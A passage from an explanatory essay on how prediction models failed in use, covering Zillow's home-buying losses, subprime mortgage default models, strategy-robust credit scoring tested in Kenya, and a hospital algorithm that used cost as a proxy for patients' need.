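| iBuyers take 90 days to complete a purchase | About 0% |
| iBuyers take 25 days, with the same accuracy | Below 1% |
| The signal is wrong for 25% of houses instead of 0.3% | Below 2% |
| Somebody rents each house until it sells | About 14% |
| Listed houses typically sell in 30 days | Close to 0% |

Sending an inspector is not an easy fix because, in these results, a delay of just ten days drives away most of the impatient sellers the business depends on.

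The last row represents a "hot" market. Listed houses sell so quickly that an iBuyer's speed is worth little to sellers, and few owners of sound houses will accept a lower price for it. About 80% of the houses that iBuyers bought after a "good" signal were faulty.

This 80% comes from a simulation, and nobody has measured the equivalent figure for Zillow's purchases. It also describes very few sales, because an iBuyer in the model that prices sensibly almost stops buying in such a market. The hidden fault in the model costs only about $1,490 to repair. If each of the 18,000 homes had a fault of that size, the repairs would total about $27 million, a small fraction of what Zillow expected to lose. But the $1,490 estimate is based on the easily valued houses that iBuyers chose in earlier years, so the faults could have been more expensive in 2021.

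Houses sold quickly in 2021. In June, the median listing found a buyer within 30 days in about 67% of American metropolitan areas, up from 5% a year earlier. This differs slightly from the measure used in the model, since a sale isn't complete until some time after the seller accepts an offer. Even so, Buchak and colleagues conclude that iBuyers should have bought fewer houses at that point, but Zillow was buying more.

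### Why the Zestimate improves when an owner lists

A company suffers more from adverse selection when its estimates have larger errors. According to *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation* (Fu, Jin and Liu, 2023), the error rates Zillow published in March 2022 put the Zestimate's median error at 1.9% for homes on the market and 6.9% for homes off it. Half of the estimates for unlisted homes therefore missed by more than 6.9%, which is larger than the 5% gap between iBuyers' purchase and sale prices.

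The main reason is probably the asking price. Zillow values a home by averaging the prices of similar homes nearby, sometimes hundreds. When the owner lists the home, Zillow also uses the asking price and the description. A seller who has just replaced the kitchen will ask for more, which raises the Zestimate even if Zillow had no record of the new kitchen.

Fu and colleagues observed this by collecting Zillow's pages for about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh roughly every two weeks from 2019 to 2021. Among the Pittsburgh homes that came up for sale, the average Zestimate rose from about $223,000 just before listing to $249,000 just after, close to the average asking price of $253,000. Much of the algorithm's accuracy for listed homes thus comes from the seller's asking price.

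iBuyers usually lack this help. In the data from the five markets, people who sold to iBuyers were about 27 percentage points less likely than other sellers to have listed their homes. The relevant error rate for a company making offers on unlisted homes is therefore closer to 6.9% than to 1.9%.

A rough calculation shows how overpayment grows with the size of the estimate's errors. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution, the company offers exactly what it estimates, and owners know the true value and accept any offer above it. The average overpayment on accepted offers is then about 0.8 times the standard deviation of the errors. A median error of 1.9% implies a standard deviation of 2.8% and an average overpayment of about 2.2%. With a median error of 6.9%, the standard deviation is 10.2% and the average overpayment is about 8.2%, or $33,000 on a $400,000 home.

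This overstates the problem, because real owners don't know exactly what their homes are worth and many will take less in return for a quick sale. Zillow also adjusted the Zestimate before making most of its early offers. Still, a published error rate describes all homes, while a company that acts on the estimates mostly buys the ones it has overvalued.

The graph of past Zestimates on each home's page doesn't reliably show how well the algorithm has performed either. Zillow produces it by running the current algorithm on old data, so it can differ a lot from the estimates visitors saw at the time. To work out how an offer based on the Zestimate would have turned out, you need the estimate from the day of the offer.

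### When the estimate influences the price

Owners look at the Zestimate before setting an asking price, so the estimate can affect the price it is meant to predict. Zillow then uses that price to estimate the value of other homes. In theory, an error could spread through a neighbourhood this way.

Nicer houses have both higher Zestimates and higher asking prices, which makes it hard to show that a higher Zestimate causes a higher asking price. Fu and colleagues addressed this by studying three changes Zillow made to its algorithm in 2019. Each change moved the estimates for most homes within a short time, while the homes stayed the same. They found that a 1% higher Zestimate before listing led owners to ask about 0.73% more. The effect was 0.58% in the month or so on either side of each change. Buyers seemed to rely on the Zestimate much less. For a given asking price, a 1% higher Zestimate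 raised the sale price by about 0.08%.

The asking-price effect is large but less than one for one, so errors shrink as they pass from one home to the next. Suppose a house's Zestimate is 10% too high, and the owner asks 7.3% too much as a result. If the algorithm values the house next door by averaging the prices of ten similar homes, including this one, its estimate rises by only 0.73%. The neighbour then asks about 0.5% too much.

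An error that affects every home in the area lasts longer, because averaging doesn't remove it. But even if each round of asking prices passed fully into the next round of estimates, a 10% error would shrink to about 2% after five rounds.

The researchers' own simulations also showed disturbances fading. They then checked this against home prices after the United States declared a national emergency over COVID-19 in March 2020. Prices in some zip codes jumped above what broader market conditions would explain, and prices in others dropped below. These gaps narrowed and disappeared within a few months, whereas they should have lasted or grown if the feedback made errors persist.

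That is reassuring for the housing market, but less so for a company that trades houses. iBuyers in the earlier data typically held a house for about 100 days, so a company could buy while an error was inflating local prices and have to sell after the error had faded.

A company that buys a house at its own estimate also learns little from the purchase about whether the estimate was accurate, because the price matches the estimate by the company's own choice. It finds out when it resells the house. According to the complaint, Zillow had cut both the work it ordered and the rates it paid contractors, many of whom then turned down jobs, leaving it with a backlog of unfinished homes. If so, the backlog delayed the resales that would have shown Zillow it was paying too much.

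### What went wrong in 2021

Zillow's explanation, given by its chief executive, Rich Barton, was that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". This is plausible. Mistakes about individual houses tend to cancel out over thousands of purchases, at least before sellers choose which offers to accept, but a mistake about where the whole market will be in four months affects every house at once. Mistakes of this kind could explain why Zillow made more than it planned in the spring and then lost heavily on its summer purchases.

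But unpredictable prices are a reason to offer less or buy fewer houses, and Zillow did neither until October 2021. Prices in most areas were also still rising that year, which should have helped anyone who owned houses for a few months.

Other iBuyers, including Opendoor, the largest in the 2013–2018 data, faced the same market. Buchak and colleagues, citing a newspaper report, write that these companies appeared to cut back their purchases in late 2021. If they did, caution was possible with the information available at the time. The evidence is thin, however, because Buchak and colleagues give no figures for individual companies. The timing of the cuts also matters, since Zillow itself had stopped signing contracts by the middle of October.

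Adverse selection is a good reason to expect trouble in a market like that of 2021, but it doesn't explain why Zillow bought so many houses. Buchak and colleagues explicitly decline to speculate about why the company expanded so aggressively. An iBuyer that offered too little in a hot market would attract few sellers, most of them with faulty houses. Zillow's purchases grew rapidly, which suggests that its offers also appealed to many sellers whose houses had no hidden faults.

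The plaintiffs' explanation does account for the growth. Barton had announced a goal of 5,000 homes a month when he returned as chief executive in 2019, and the complaint describes executives as intent on reaching it. A company can buy more houses by paying more for them. While offers followed the model, a rise in purchases was some evidence that Zillow was pricing well enough to attract sellers. Once managers added several percent to offers to reach a target, a rise mainly showed that Zillow was paying more. The number of homes bought was a measure that had become a target, which is Goodhart's law in Strathern's sense.

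The alleged overlays are also about the size needed to explain the losses. They averaged 4% to 8%, and the expected losses come to roughly 8% of the price of a typical home. The comparison is approximate because the overlays reportedly ended in August, while the losses include homes bought later. The calculation above also shows that adverse selection alone could produce a loss of that size if owners were very well informed.

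The overlays may have been defensible at first. If Zillow was making nearly 6% per home and wanted no more than 2%, raising offers by 4% would have brought its profit back within that limit, while raising them by 6% would have used up the whole profit. But the overlays would work only if prices kept rising faster than the models predicted, as they had in the spring. And if the June upgrade had already corrected part of the underestimate, the overlays corrected that part again.

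On that reading, the company and the plaintiffs describe parts of the same mistake. Managers turned an error the model had made under one set of conditions into a fixed percentage and applied it to thousands of homes as conditions changed. Adverse selection would then have added to the loss, especially on homes that no pricing expert had seen.

This account seems the most likely, but it depends on allegations that Zillow's lawyers disputed and no court has tested. Comparing the resale results of homes bought with and without an overlay would be a better test. If the overlays caused most of the loss, the two groups should have been in similar condition, but Zillow should have lost much more on the homes bought with an overlay. If adverse selection caused most of it, both groups should contain an unusual number of houses with faults that the algorithm missed. A trial might have made the records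 needed for this comparison public, and the settlement makes their release less likely.

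## Subprime mortgages: how lending by the numbers broke the default models

Zillow had to price houses without knowing what their owners knew, and American mortgage investors had a related problem in the 2000s. Their statistical models for predicting defaults had been accurate partly because loan officers rejected risky borrowers for reasons the models left out. Once lenders had less reason to screen out such borrowers, far more people defaulted than the models predicted.

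Subprime mortgages are home loans to people with poor credit records. A lender can keep such a loan and collect the repayments, or securitise it by selling it to investors, who pool thousands of loans and trade securities backed by them. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, report that lenders securitised about 30% of new subprime loans in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006. The value of each security depended on a model's estimate of how many borrowers would default. Over eight months from July 2007, an index tied to the top-rated securities fell by about 45%. In November 2007, the rating agency Standard & Poor's raised its model's predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60%.

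### What a loan officer can find out

Hard information about a borrower is anything the lender can document and pass on, such as a credit score or a loan-to-value ratio. The usual American credit score, FICO, summarises how someone has handled debt. Nearly all scores fall between 500 and 800, and a higher score means lower risk. The loan-to-value ratio is the loan as a percentage of the home's value, so a borrower who puts down 10% has a ratio of 90%.

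Soft information is information that an outsider can't verify. A loan officer who talks to an applicant may find out that the applicant's employer is about to cut jobs, or realise that an appraiser has inflated the value of the house.

Soft information takes time to collect, and a lender that sells its loans gains little from it. Suppose 100 people apply for a loan, all with a credit score of 600 and a loan-to-value ratio of 90%. Of these, 70 have secure jobs and 30 are likely to lose theirs. The lender can tell them apart only by interviewing each applicant, which costs $300. If it keeps the loans, it loses an average of $10,000 on each one made to a borrower with an insecure job. But it makes $2,000 on any loan it sells, because investors see the same score and ratio for everyone.

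If the lender keeps every loan, interviewing all 100 applicants costs $30,000 and saves $300,000. If it sells every loan, the interviews still cost $30,000, and turning down the 30 insecure applicants gives up another $60,000 in profit. In practice, investors often picked loans at random from a batch, so a lender didn't know in advance which ones it would keep. In this example, interviews stop being worthwhile once the chance of selling a loan exceeds 75%.

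Rajan and colleagues prove that such a threshold exists in a more general model. Investors in the model expect a lender that sells most of its loans to skip the interviews, and they pay less for its loans as a result. A lender that does interview people can't prove it, so it gets the same low price as everyone else.

In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act tried to restore the incentive by requiring firms that securitise mortgages to keep a 5% interest in them. In the example, a 5% interest would not be enough because the lender has to expect to keep a quarter of its loans, though the real numbers could be quite different.

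Lenders also used soft information to set interest rates, so the rates show when they stopped using it. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates on new subprime loans in 1997 and almost 50% by 2006. The spread of rates among borrowers with the same credit score also shrank, by about 6.8% a year for scores below 600 and 2.5% a year for higher scores, so the change was greatest among the borrowers for whom an interview was most useful.

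*The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), the journal version of the study, concludes that lenders came to base rates only on the variables they reported to investors. That may be slightly too strong, since adding the type of loan and the level of documentation raised the 2006 figure only to about 57%. But the trend is clear, and anyone with the loan records could have calculated it each year without waiting to see who defaulted.

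### How screening made the model look accurate

Suppose 5% of borrowers with secure jobs default, and 35% of those with insecure jobs. As long as the lender interviews everybody, it lends only to the 70 secure applicants, and 5% of its borrowers default. A statistician who has only the hard information will conclude that a score of 600 and a ratio of 90% mean a 5% risk, which is correct for the loans in the records.

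When the lender stops interviewing, it lends to all 100 applicants, and the default rate rises to 14% (0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 35%). The model still predicts 5% because the applicants and their scores are the same as before.

The error is smaller where there are fewer bad risks to screen out. If only 2 of 100 applicants with a score of 750 have insecure jobs, lending to all 100 raises the default rate from 5% to 5.6%.

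More data from the years of careful screening would not have helped. It would have made the 5% estimate more precise, but the records had no repayment history for the people loan officers had refused.

This is an example of the Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas. A relationship estimated from past data depends on the incentives people had at the time, so it may no longer hold once a new policy or practice changes those incentives.

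It also resembles the causal form of Goodhart's law, because the default models probably helped cause the change that made them fail. Investors are more willing to buy thousands of loans they have never inspected if there is an accepted way to value them from reported data. The models provided one, and lenders then had less reason to collect other information. How much the models contributed is unclear, because Rajan and colleagues study the effect of securitisation as a whole.

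### Testing an old model on new loans

The researchers tested this by fitting a default model to subprime loans issued from 1997 to 2000, when lenders securitised about 35% of them on average. They applied the same model, unchanged, to loans issued from 2001 to 2006, when lenders securitised about 70% on average. Even in the early years, the data contained only loans that lenders had sold. But if lenders didn't know which loans they would sell, they had reason to screen all of them.

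The model was a logistic regression that estimated the probability that a borrower would default within two years, based on the credit score, loan-to-value ratio, interest rate, type of loan and any penalty for early repayment. It had separate coefficients for borrowers who fully documented their income and assets and for those who didn't. In the early years, the interest rate probably reflected some soft information, because loan officers charged more when something worried them. By 2006, the rate mostly repeated the information in the score and ratio.

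The model predicted too few defaults in every year from 2001, and the gap grew. Of the loans issued in 2004, 13.9% defaulted within two years, while the model predicted about 6.1%. The gap was 14.7 percentage points for loans issued in 2005 and 25.5 points for 2006.

The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and high loan-to-value ratios. For loans issued from 2003 on, they were also much larger for borrowers without full documentation. These are the borrowers about whom a loan officer could have learned the most.

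Models often do worse on new data, so the researchers also tested this one on loans issued in 1999 and 2000, when lenders still kept most of their loans. They used earlier loans without full documentation to predict defaults on similar loans from those two years. The average error was close to zero.

### How much was due to house prices

Falling house prices can't explain why the model was already too optimistic about loans issued up to 2004. They do make defaults more likely, because they leave some people owing more than their home is worth, but a national index of house prices didn't fall below its level of two years earlier until August 2007.

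For later loans, the researchers put their theory to a harder test. They refitted the model each year on all earlier loans and added the actual change in house prices in the borrower's state over the two years after the loan, which no forecaster could have known at the time. The table shows how many percentage points the average predicted default rate fell short of the actual one.

| Year of loan | Model fitted on 1997–2000 | Model refitted on all earlier years | Refitted model with later house prices |
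|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

House prices account for about half of the error that remained after refitting. The newer data already included many poorly screened loans, so the improvement from refitting alone is not evidence against the screening explanation.

Poor screening may not explain all of the remaining error. House prices had mostly risen before 2006, so the model had little data on how borrowers behave when prices fall and may have underestimated the effect. Poor screening and falling prices may also have made each other worse, a possibility that Rajan and colleagues mention but don't model.

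The loans issued from 2001 to 2004 are more convincing evidence, because adding house prices barely changed the errors. But for 2001 and 2002, the errors were about the same for borrowers with and without full documentation, whereas we would expect a difference under the screening explanation.

The researchers considered two other explanations and found evidence against both. The first was that securitisation gave lenders cheaper funding, so they knowingly accepted riskier borrowers. Lenders should then have charged those borrowers more, which would have widened the range of interest rates at each credit score, but the range narrowed. The second was that borrowers artificially raised their scores before applying, in which case the scores should have dropped soon afterwards. In a second set of loan records, such drops were more common among people with high scores, while the model had failed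 mainly on people with low ones.

Rating agencies don't seem to have allowed for the default models' errors. The safest securities in each pool had a cushion, because other investors took the first losses. If the agencies had known where the models were failing, the pools with the largest prediction errors should have had the thickest cushions, but the relationship between the two was weak at best.

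### The dispute over a score of 620

Some of the best-known evidence about securitisation and screening comes from loans to borrowers with credit scores near 620. Guidelines from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy American mortgages, cautioned against lending to people with scores below that number. A borrower with a score of 621 is hardly different from one with 619, yet lenders made noticeably more loans just above the cutoff, and those loans defaulted more often than the ones just below it.

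Benjamin Keys and co-authors took this as a sign of lax screening. They argued that investors bought loans more readily if the borrower's credit score was at least 620. Lenders were therefore more likely to be left with loans just below the cutoff, so they checked those applicants more carefully.

Two other researchers, Ryan Bubb and Alex Kaufman, explained the same pattern without securitisation. Looking into an applicant costs about the same whatever the score, but it is more useful when the applicant is risky. Even a lender that keeps all its loans might therefore, as a rule of thumb, investigate only applicants below a certain score, and the guidelines made 620 an obvious cutoff.

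Both accounts predict more loans and more defaults just above 620. Only Keys and co-authors' account also requires lenders to have sold a larger share of the loans just above 620 than of those just below. Bubb and Kaufman concluded that loan records favoured their own explanation. If they are right, the jump in defaults at 620 doesn't show that securitisation made lenders careless. The evidence from the default models could still hold, because it compares different years instead of neighbouring scores.

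On either account, people with slightly worse scores defaulted less because somebody had looked into them more closely, which can't be explained by a model that uses only the score.

### When applicants change their behaviour

In the mortgage market, it was mainly lenders who changed their behavior. Gamba and Hennessy's *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction* examines the case where borrowers inflate a figure that goes into their credit score. In their model, the weakest borrowers gain the most, because a small rise in a low score cuts the interest rate more than the same rise in a high score. Encouraging the practice can sometimes be the lender's best choice. If all borrowers inflate the figure by the same fixed amount, the lender can correct for it and predict as well as if nobody had.

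A field experiment in Kenya tested how people respond in practice. Some lenders there offer loans through apps that score applicants on how they use their phones. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites an estimate that 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding at the time. It also cites a news report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out one lender's rule and took $30,000 in a day.

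Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they used cash rewards instead. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded activity such as calls and texts, but not their content. In some weeks, the app paid participants for a single behaviour, such as 3 Kenyan shillings (about 3 US cents) for every text they sent.

The researchers used the responses to estimate how costly each behaviour is to change. As in Hennessy and Goodhart's model of loan applicants, they assumed that a person who earns β per unit changes the behaviour by β/c, where c measures that cost. In the study's online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) put c at 0.035 for sent texts and 0.48 for outgoing calls, measured in US cents. A reward of one cent per action therefore produces about 29 extra texts a week, but only about two extra calls.

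Next, the researchers built rules that paid people according to characteristics predicted from their phone use, such as income. The standard method finds the weights that minimise the average of

(y − α − βx)²,

where y is the payment a person should get, x is their normal behaviour, and α is a constant. The alternative, which the researchers call strategy-robust, minimises the average of

(y − α − β(x + β/c))².

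The added β/c is how much the person will change the behaviour once the rule rewards it. If c were the same for everyone, changing α would correct for this. But people at the 90th percentile found it 2.5 times as easy to change their behaviour as people at the 10th, so a high score could reflect either a high income or skill at gaming the rule. The robust method therefore gives less weight to behaviours that are easy to change.

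Richer participants tended to make more calls and send fewer texts. In an earlier version of the study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), the standard rule for income added 0.625 cents per call and deducted 0.395 cents per text. The robust rule added almost as much per call, 0.542 cents, but deducted only 0.107 cents per text.

On data from weeks without incentives, the standard rules were slightly more accurate, with a typical error of $3.70, against $3.75 for the robust ones. When participants could see the rule that determined their pay, the typical error was $4.93 for the standard rules and $4.31 for the robust ones. In the 2025 version, disclosure worsened performance by 23% for the standard rules and 9.3% for the robust ones, with standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points.

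None of these rules was very accurate, given that the average payment was only about $3. Twelve measures of phone use together explained only about 2% of the variation in income. The robust rules also did slightly better when participants didn't know how the app calculated their pay ($3.80 compared with $4.00). Björkegren and colleagues suggest that this may be because the robust method shrinks the weights more, so some of its advantage may have little to do with gaming.

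A company that finds people gaming its model often just retrains it on newer data. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this with three behaviours, one of which was very informative but easy to fake. The first rule relied heavily on that behaviour, so people faked it. The retrained rule gave it almost no weight, so people stopped faking it. That made it informative again, and the next rule relied on it again. This cycle was still going after a thousand rounds. Each rule looked accurate on the data used to fit it, but the average squared error in use was 4,198 for the first rule and 1,491 for the second, compared with about 7 for the robust rule. The researchers chose the settings to show how bad the problem can get, so a real system may do much better.

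A robust rule of this kind would not have prevented the mortgage models from failing, because it allows only for changes in the behaviour of the people it scores. Investors would also have needed to know how much the loan officers' judgement was reducing defaults. Lenders could have measured this by approving a random sample of the applicants their officers wanted to refuse and recording how many defaulted.

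## A hospital care programme: predicting cost to find the sick

The mortgage models failed after lenders changed how they chose borrowers. Even without such a change, an accurate model can lead to bad decisions if it predicts something other than what the organisation cares about. American health systems have used such a model to find patients who need extra care. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and it gave Black patients the same scores as considerably healthier white patients.

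*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied the model at a large academic hospital. The paper doesn't name the product, but *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) identifies it as ImpactPro, from the health company Optum.

### How the programme chose patients

The hospital ran a "high-risk care management" programme, which gives people with complex health problems extra help, such as a dedicated team of nurses and additional primary care appointments. This is expensive, so health systems try to offer it to the patients who will benefit most. They can't observe who will benefit, so they assume it is the people with the greatest needs, and they use a model to predict those needs. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year.

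The model used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict the total cost of that patient's care in the following year. Race was not an input. Cost served as a proxy for need, which was reasonable on its face because sicker people generally receive more care, insurers keep good records of what they pay, and one aim of the programme was to save money.

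The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment if their score was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctor, who received information from the patients' records and considered whether the programme would help them.

Obermeyer and colleagues had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients, all insured. The records included diagnoses and laboratory results as well as costs, so the researchers could check how ill the patients with a given score were.

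### Equal scores, unequal illness

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with equal scores.

However, the score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost an average of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. Anyone who checked only how well the model predicted cost would have found little wrong.

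The two results are consistent because Black patients received less care for the same level of illness. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost about $1,801 less per year than white patients. They had lower costs for inpatient surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Even insured patients may struggle to get to a clinic or take time off work. Trust may also matter. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor.

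Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of treatment a year for people who get care easily, and $1,600 for people who don't. If a programme accepts everyone with a predicted cost of at least $8,000, someone in the first group qualifies with four conditions, but someone in the second group needs five. This difference would remain even if the model predicted every bill exactly.

The relationship between cost and illness already differed between the two groups before the hospital acted on it, so this isn't a Goodhart effect in the strict sense, where acting on a relationship breaks it.

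The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. The Black share of patients who were automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real model would probably achieve a smaller change, because the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which a hospital has to predict.

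### What the doctors changed

Patients who scored above the upper threshold were selected for the programme by default. Between the two thresholds, the score was only an input to a doctor's decision, and a doctor who knew the patient could notice that a low predicted cost didn't mean good health.

Enrolled patients made up 1.3% of the sample, less than half the share above the upper threshold, so being automatically identified didn't guarantee a place. Obermeyer and colleagues compared this group with the groups that other selection rules would have enrolled.

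| How the programme fills its places | Share of enrolled patients who are Black | Share of the population's chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Worst predicted health among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost overall | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Worst predicted health overall | 29.2% | 7.6% |

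The second row shows the result if the programme had enrolled the same number of people at each score but picked them at random. Compared with that lottery, actual enrolment raised the Black share by 0.9 percentage points, or about 12 of roughly 1,300 enrolments, which could easily be chance. Choosing by predicted health at the same scores would have raised it by 8.6 points, so discretion closed at most about a tenth of the gap.

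The last column shows that the enrolled patients had no more chronic conditions than patients chosen by lottery would have had. Patients chosen by a model that predicted health could have had nearly twice as many, with the same number of people enrolled from each score level.

The doctors may not be entirely to blame. The programme had other eligibility rules, such as excluding people in nursing homes, and the simulations ignored them. The figures also combine patients from both sides of the upper threshold, so we can't tell from them whether doctors did better where they had the choice. And nobody prompted a doctor to consider a sick patient who scored below the 55th percentile. Still, these results give little support to the idea that a doctor's review made the choice of target variable unimportant, and staff elsewhere have also used their discretion with mixed results.

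### Changing the target variable

The researchers then trained three new models on the same kind of data. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. For each model, the table describes the highest-scoring 3% of patients held back from training.

| Target variable | Black share | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
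|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Each model was best at finding what it was trained to find, but the differences were modest, and a developer could have defended choosing any of the three. Yet the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first model to the last.

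The best target depends on the programme's purpose. If it is meant to save money, avoidable cost seems a better target than total cost, because such programmes work mainly by preventing crises that put people in hospital, and they increase some other spending, such as on primary care. If it is meant to help the sickest people, predicting illness is more direct.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own data for about 3.7 million commercially insured patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The two teams then kept the model's inputs and training method but changed its target to an index combining predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

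That figure comes from a test on past records. Obermeyer and colleagues report a plan to include improvements in a later version of the product, but they don't report any change in who got care. According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, they also offered other organisations free help with removing bias from health care algorithms.

### What later work adds

Health organisations still rely heavily on such models. In *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*, a 2023 study, one organisation that pays for care said it used algorithms in "almost every aspect of our business", including care management. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management*, a 2026 review, states that researchers often use spending or the number of visits as a proxy for health, though it doesn't estimate how often.

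*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) also gives qualified support for the change of target. It compared Black and white patients using a statistical measure of how a model learns from each group's data. Among patients classed as high-risk by predicted total cost, the two groups differed by 0.47 on this measure. When predicted chronic conditions determined who was high-risk, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but significant differences remained among lower-risk patients.

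*Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (November 2026) re-examines the original case using 48,784 patient-years of synthetic data that Obermeyer and colleagues generated from the hospital's records and released. Reanalysing these data can improve methods for finding bias but can't show which targets health systems use today.

A hospital that changes its target also needs a new way to check the result. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical AI before use, recommends auditing a model against a measure of need that meets three conditions:

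- It doesn't depend on the target variable or on the data used to construct the target.
- A clinician would accept it as a measure of need, as opposed to use of services.
- It comes from outside the data that feed the model.

By this standard, the laboratory results are better evidence of the original bias than the count of chronic conditions is, because the model's inputs already included diagnoses. A hospital that trains a model to predict chronic conditions can't use the same count to show that the model is fair. People who seldom see a doctor probably have undiagnosed illnesses, so that count may also understate their needs, though less severely than cost does.

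### The case against "predictive optimization"

Wang and colleagues doubt that adjustments like these are enough. They use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict a future outcome for individuals and then base decisions about those individuals on the prediction. They examined eight such systems, including Optum's and others for bail, hiring and lending, and raised seven objections:

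1. **Prediction and intervention.** Knowing who is at risk doesn't tell an organisation whom it can help. A student may be likely to drop out because of a planned move to another city, and extra tutoring won't change that.
2. **Mismatched targets.** The target variable often differs from what the organisation cares about, as cost differs from need.
3. **Changed populations.** The people in the training data differ from those the model will score. Medical records, for example, contain less about people who avoid hospitals.
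4. **Limits to prediction.** Many outcomes are hard to predict with any method, and performance in use can fall short of what developers report.
5. **Unequal errors.** If two groups have different rates of the outcome, a score that is equally well calibrated for both can't also give them equal rates of false alarms.
6. **Contestability.** People need to be able to understand and challenge a decision, but providing for this uses up much of the time that automation saves.
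7. **Goodhart's law.** People change their behaviour to get a better score. Critics of a proposal to allocate kidneys by predicted years of life gained worried that it would give patients less reason to protect their kidneys, since those whose kidneys failed at a younger age would be more likely to get a transplant.

Wang and colleagues found direct evidence that Optum's software had a mismatched target and problems with its training population. Their evidence on the other five points was partial or came from similar systems.

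"Against Predictive Optimization" concludes that predictive optimization is "presumptively illegitimate", meaning developers should have to justify each system before anyone uses it. They would have less to justify where the stakes are low, where people can go elsewhere, or where the system gives people an opportunity rather than a burden. A place in a care programme is an opportunity, but a very sick patient may lose a lot by missing it.

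### How far a better target answers the critics

Obermeyer and colleagues are more optimistic and conclude that biases caused by the choice of target can be fixed. The 84% reduction largely answers the objection about mismatched targets in this case. It also weakens the objection about unequal errors, because much of the inequality came from the target.

Some of the other objections apply to any way of sharing out scarce places. Doctors can't reliably foresee who will become seriously ill either, and a patient nobody considers has no decision to appeal against. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, therefore stress comparing a model with what the organisation would do without it. The paper's provisional author list includes all four people who wrote *Against Predictive Optimization*. Johnson and Zhang call what the organisation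 would do without the model the "bureaucratic counterfactual". They studied it in the allocation of American housing vouchers and found that the priority categories reflected a loose mix of values, including local ties and traditional ideas about who deserves help.

The comparison should also include the best simple rule available. Wang and colleagues point out that a well-designed formula people can work out by hand is often about as accurate as a machine learning model. They also praise the early American rollout of COVID-19 vaccines, which set priority by categories such as age and occupation, so people could see their place in the order and argue about it.

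At the hospital, a model that predicted health would have enrolled patients with more than twice as many chronic conditions as those who joined. But the doctors chose from patients the cost model had selected, so the study doesn't show whom they would have chosen without it. It also doesn't test a simple rule.

The objection about intervention still applies with a better target. Jon Kleinberg and co-authors have argued that some decisions need only a prediction. One is whether to take an umbrella, because carrying it doesn't affect the rain and its benefit is obvious if it rains. Their main example is withholding hip and knee replacements from patients who are likely to die within a year. They estimate that replacing the riskiest 10% of recipients with other patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations but postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived, or almost four for each futile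 operation. Wang and colleagues add that patients with the same risk of death may benefit from surgery by very different amounts.

The sickest patients aren't necessarily the ones a care programme would help most. An extra nurse may be unable to help some of them, but might keep someone with fewer illnesses but badly controlled diabetes out of hospital. One alternative that Wang and colleagues suggest is a lottery among people who meet a minimum standard. If a hospital drew lots among patients with similar needs, it could compare those who got a place with those who didn't and learn who benefits.

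Results from education show why this matters. Liu and colleagues describe a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which an advising programme that used student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. A study of Wisconsin's system for predicting which pupils would drop out found little or no effect.

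## Nursing home stays: the dispute over a predicted length of stay used as an end date

American insurers have used a model that predicts how long a patient will stay in a nursing home. Patients and their families are suing UnitedHealth, the country's largest health insurer, and accuse it of using the prediction to decide when to stop paying. UnitedHealth denies this.

The patients belong to Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the public health insurance for Americans over 65 and some younger disabled people. Many older people need nursing or physical therapy after they leave hospital. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days of this care in a nursing home. For decades, some nursing homes made money by keeping patients longer than necessary, whereas a Medicare Advantage insurer saves money when patients leave sooner.

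### What nH Predict estimates

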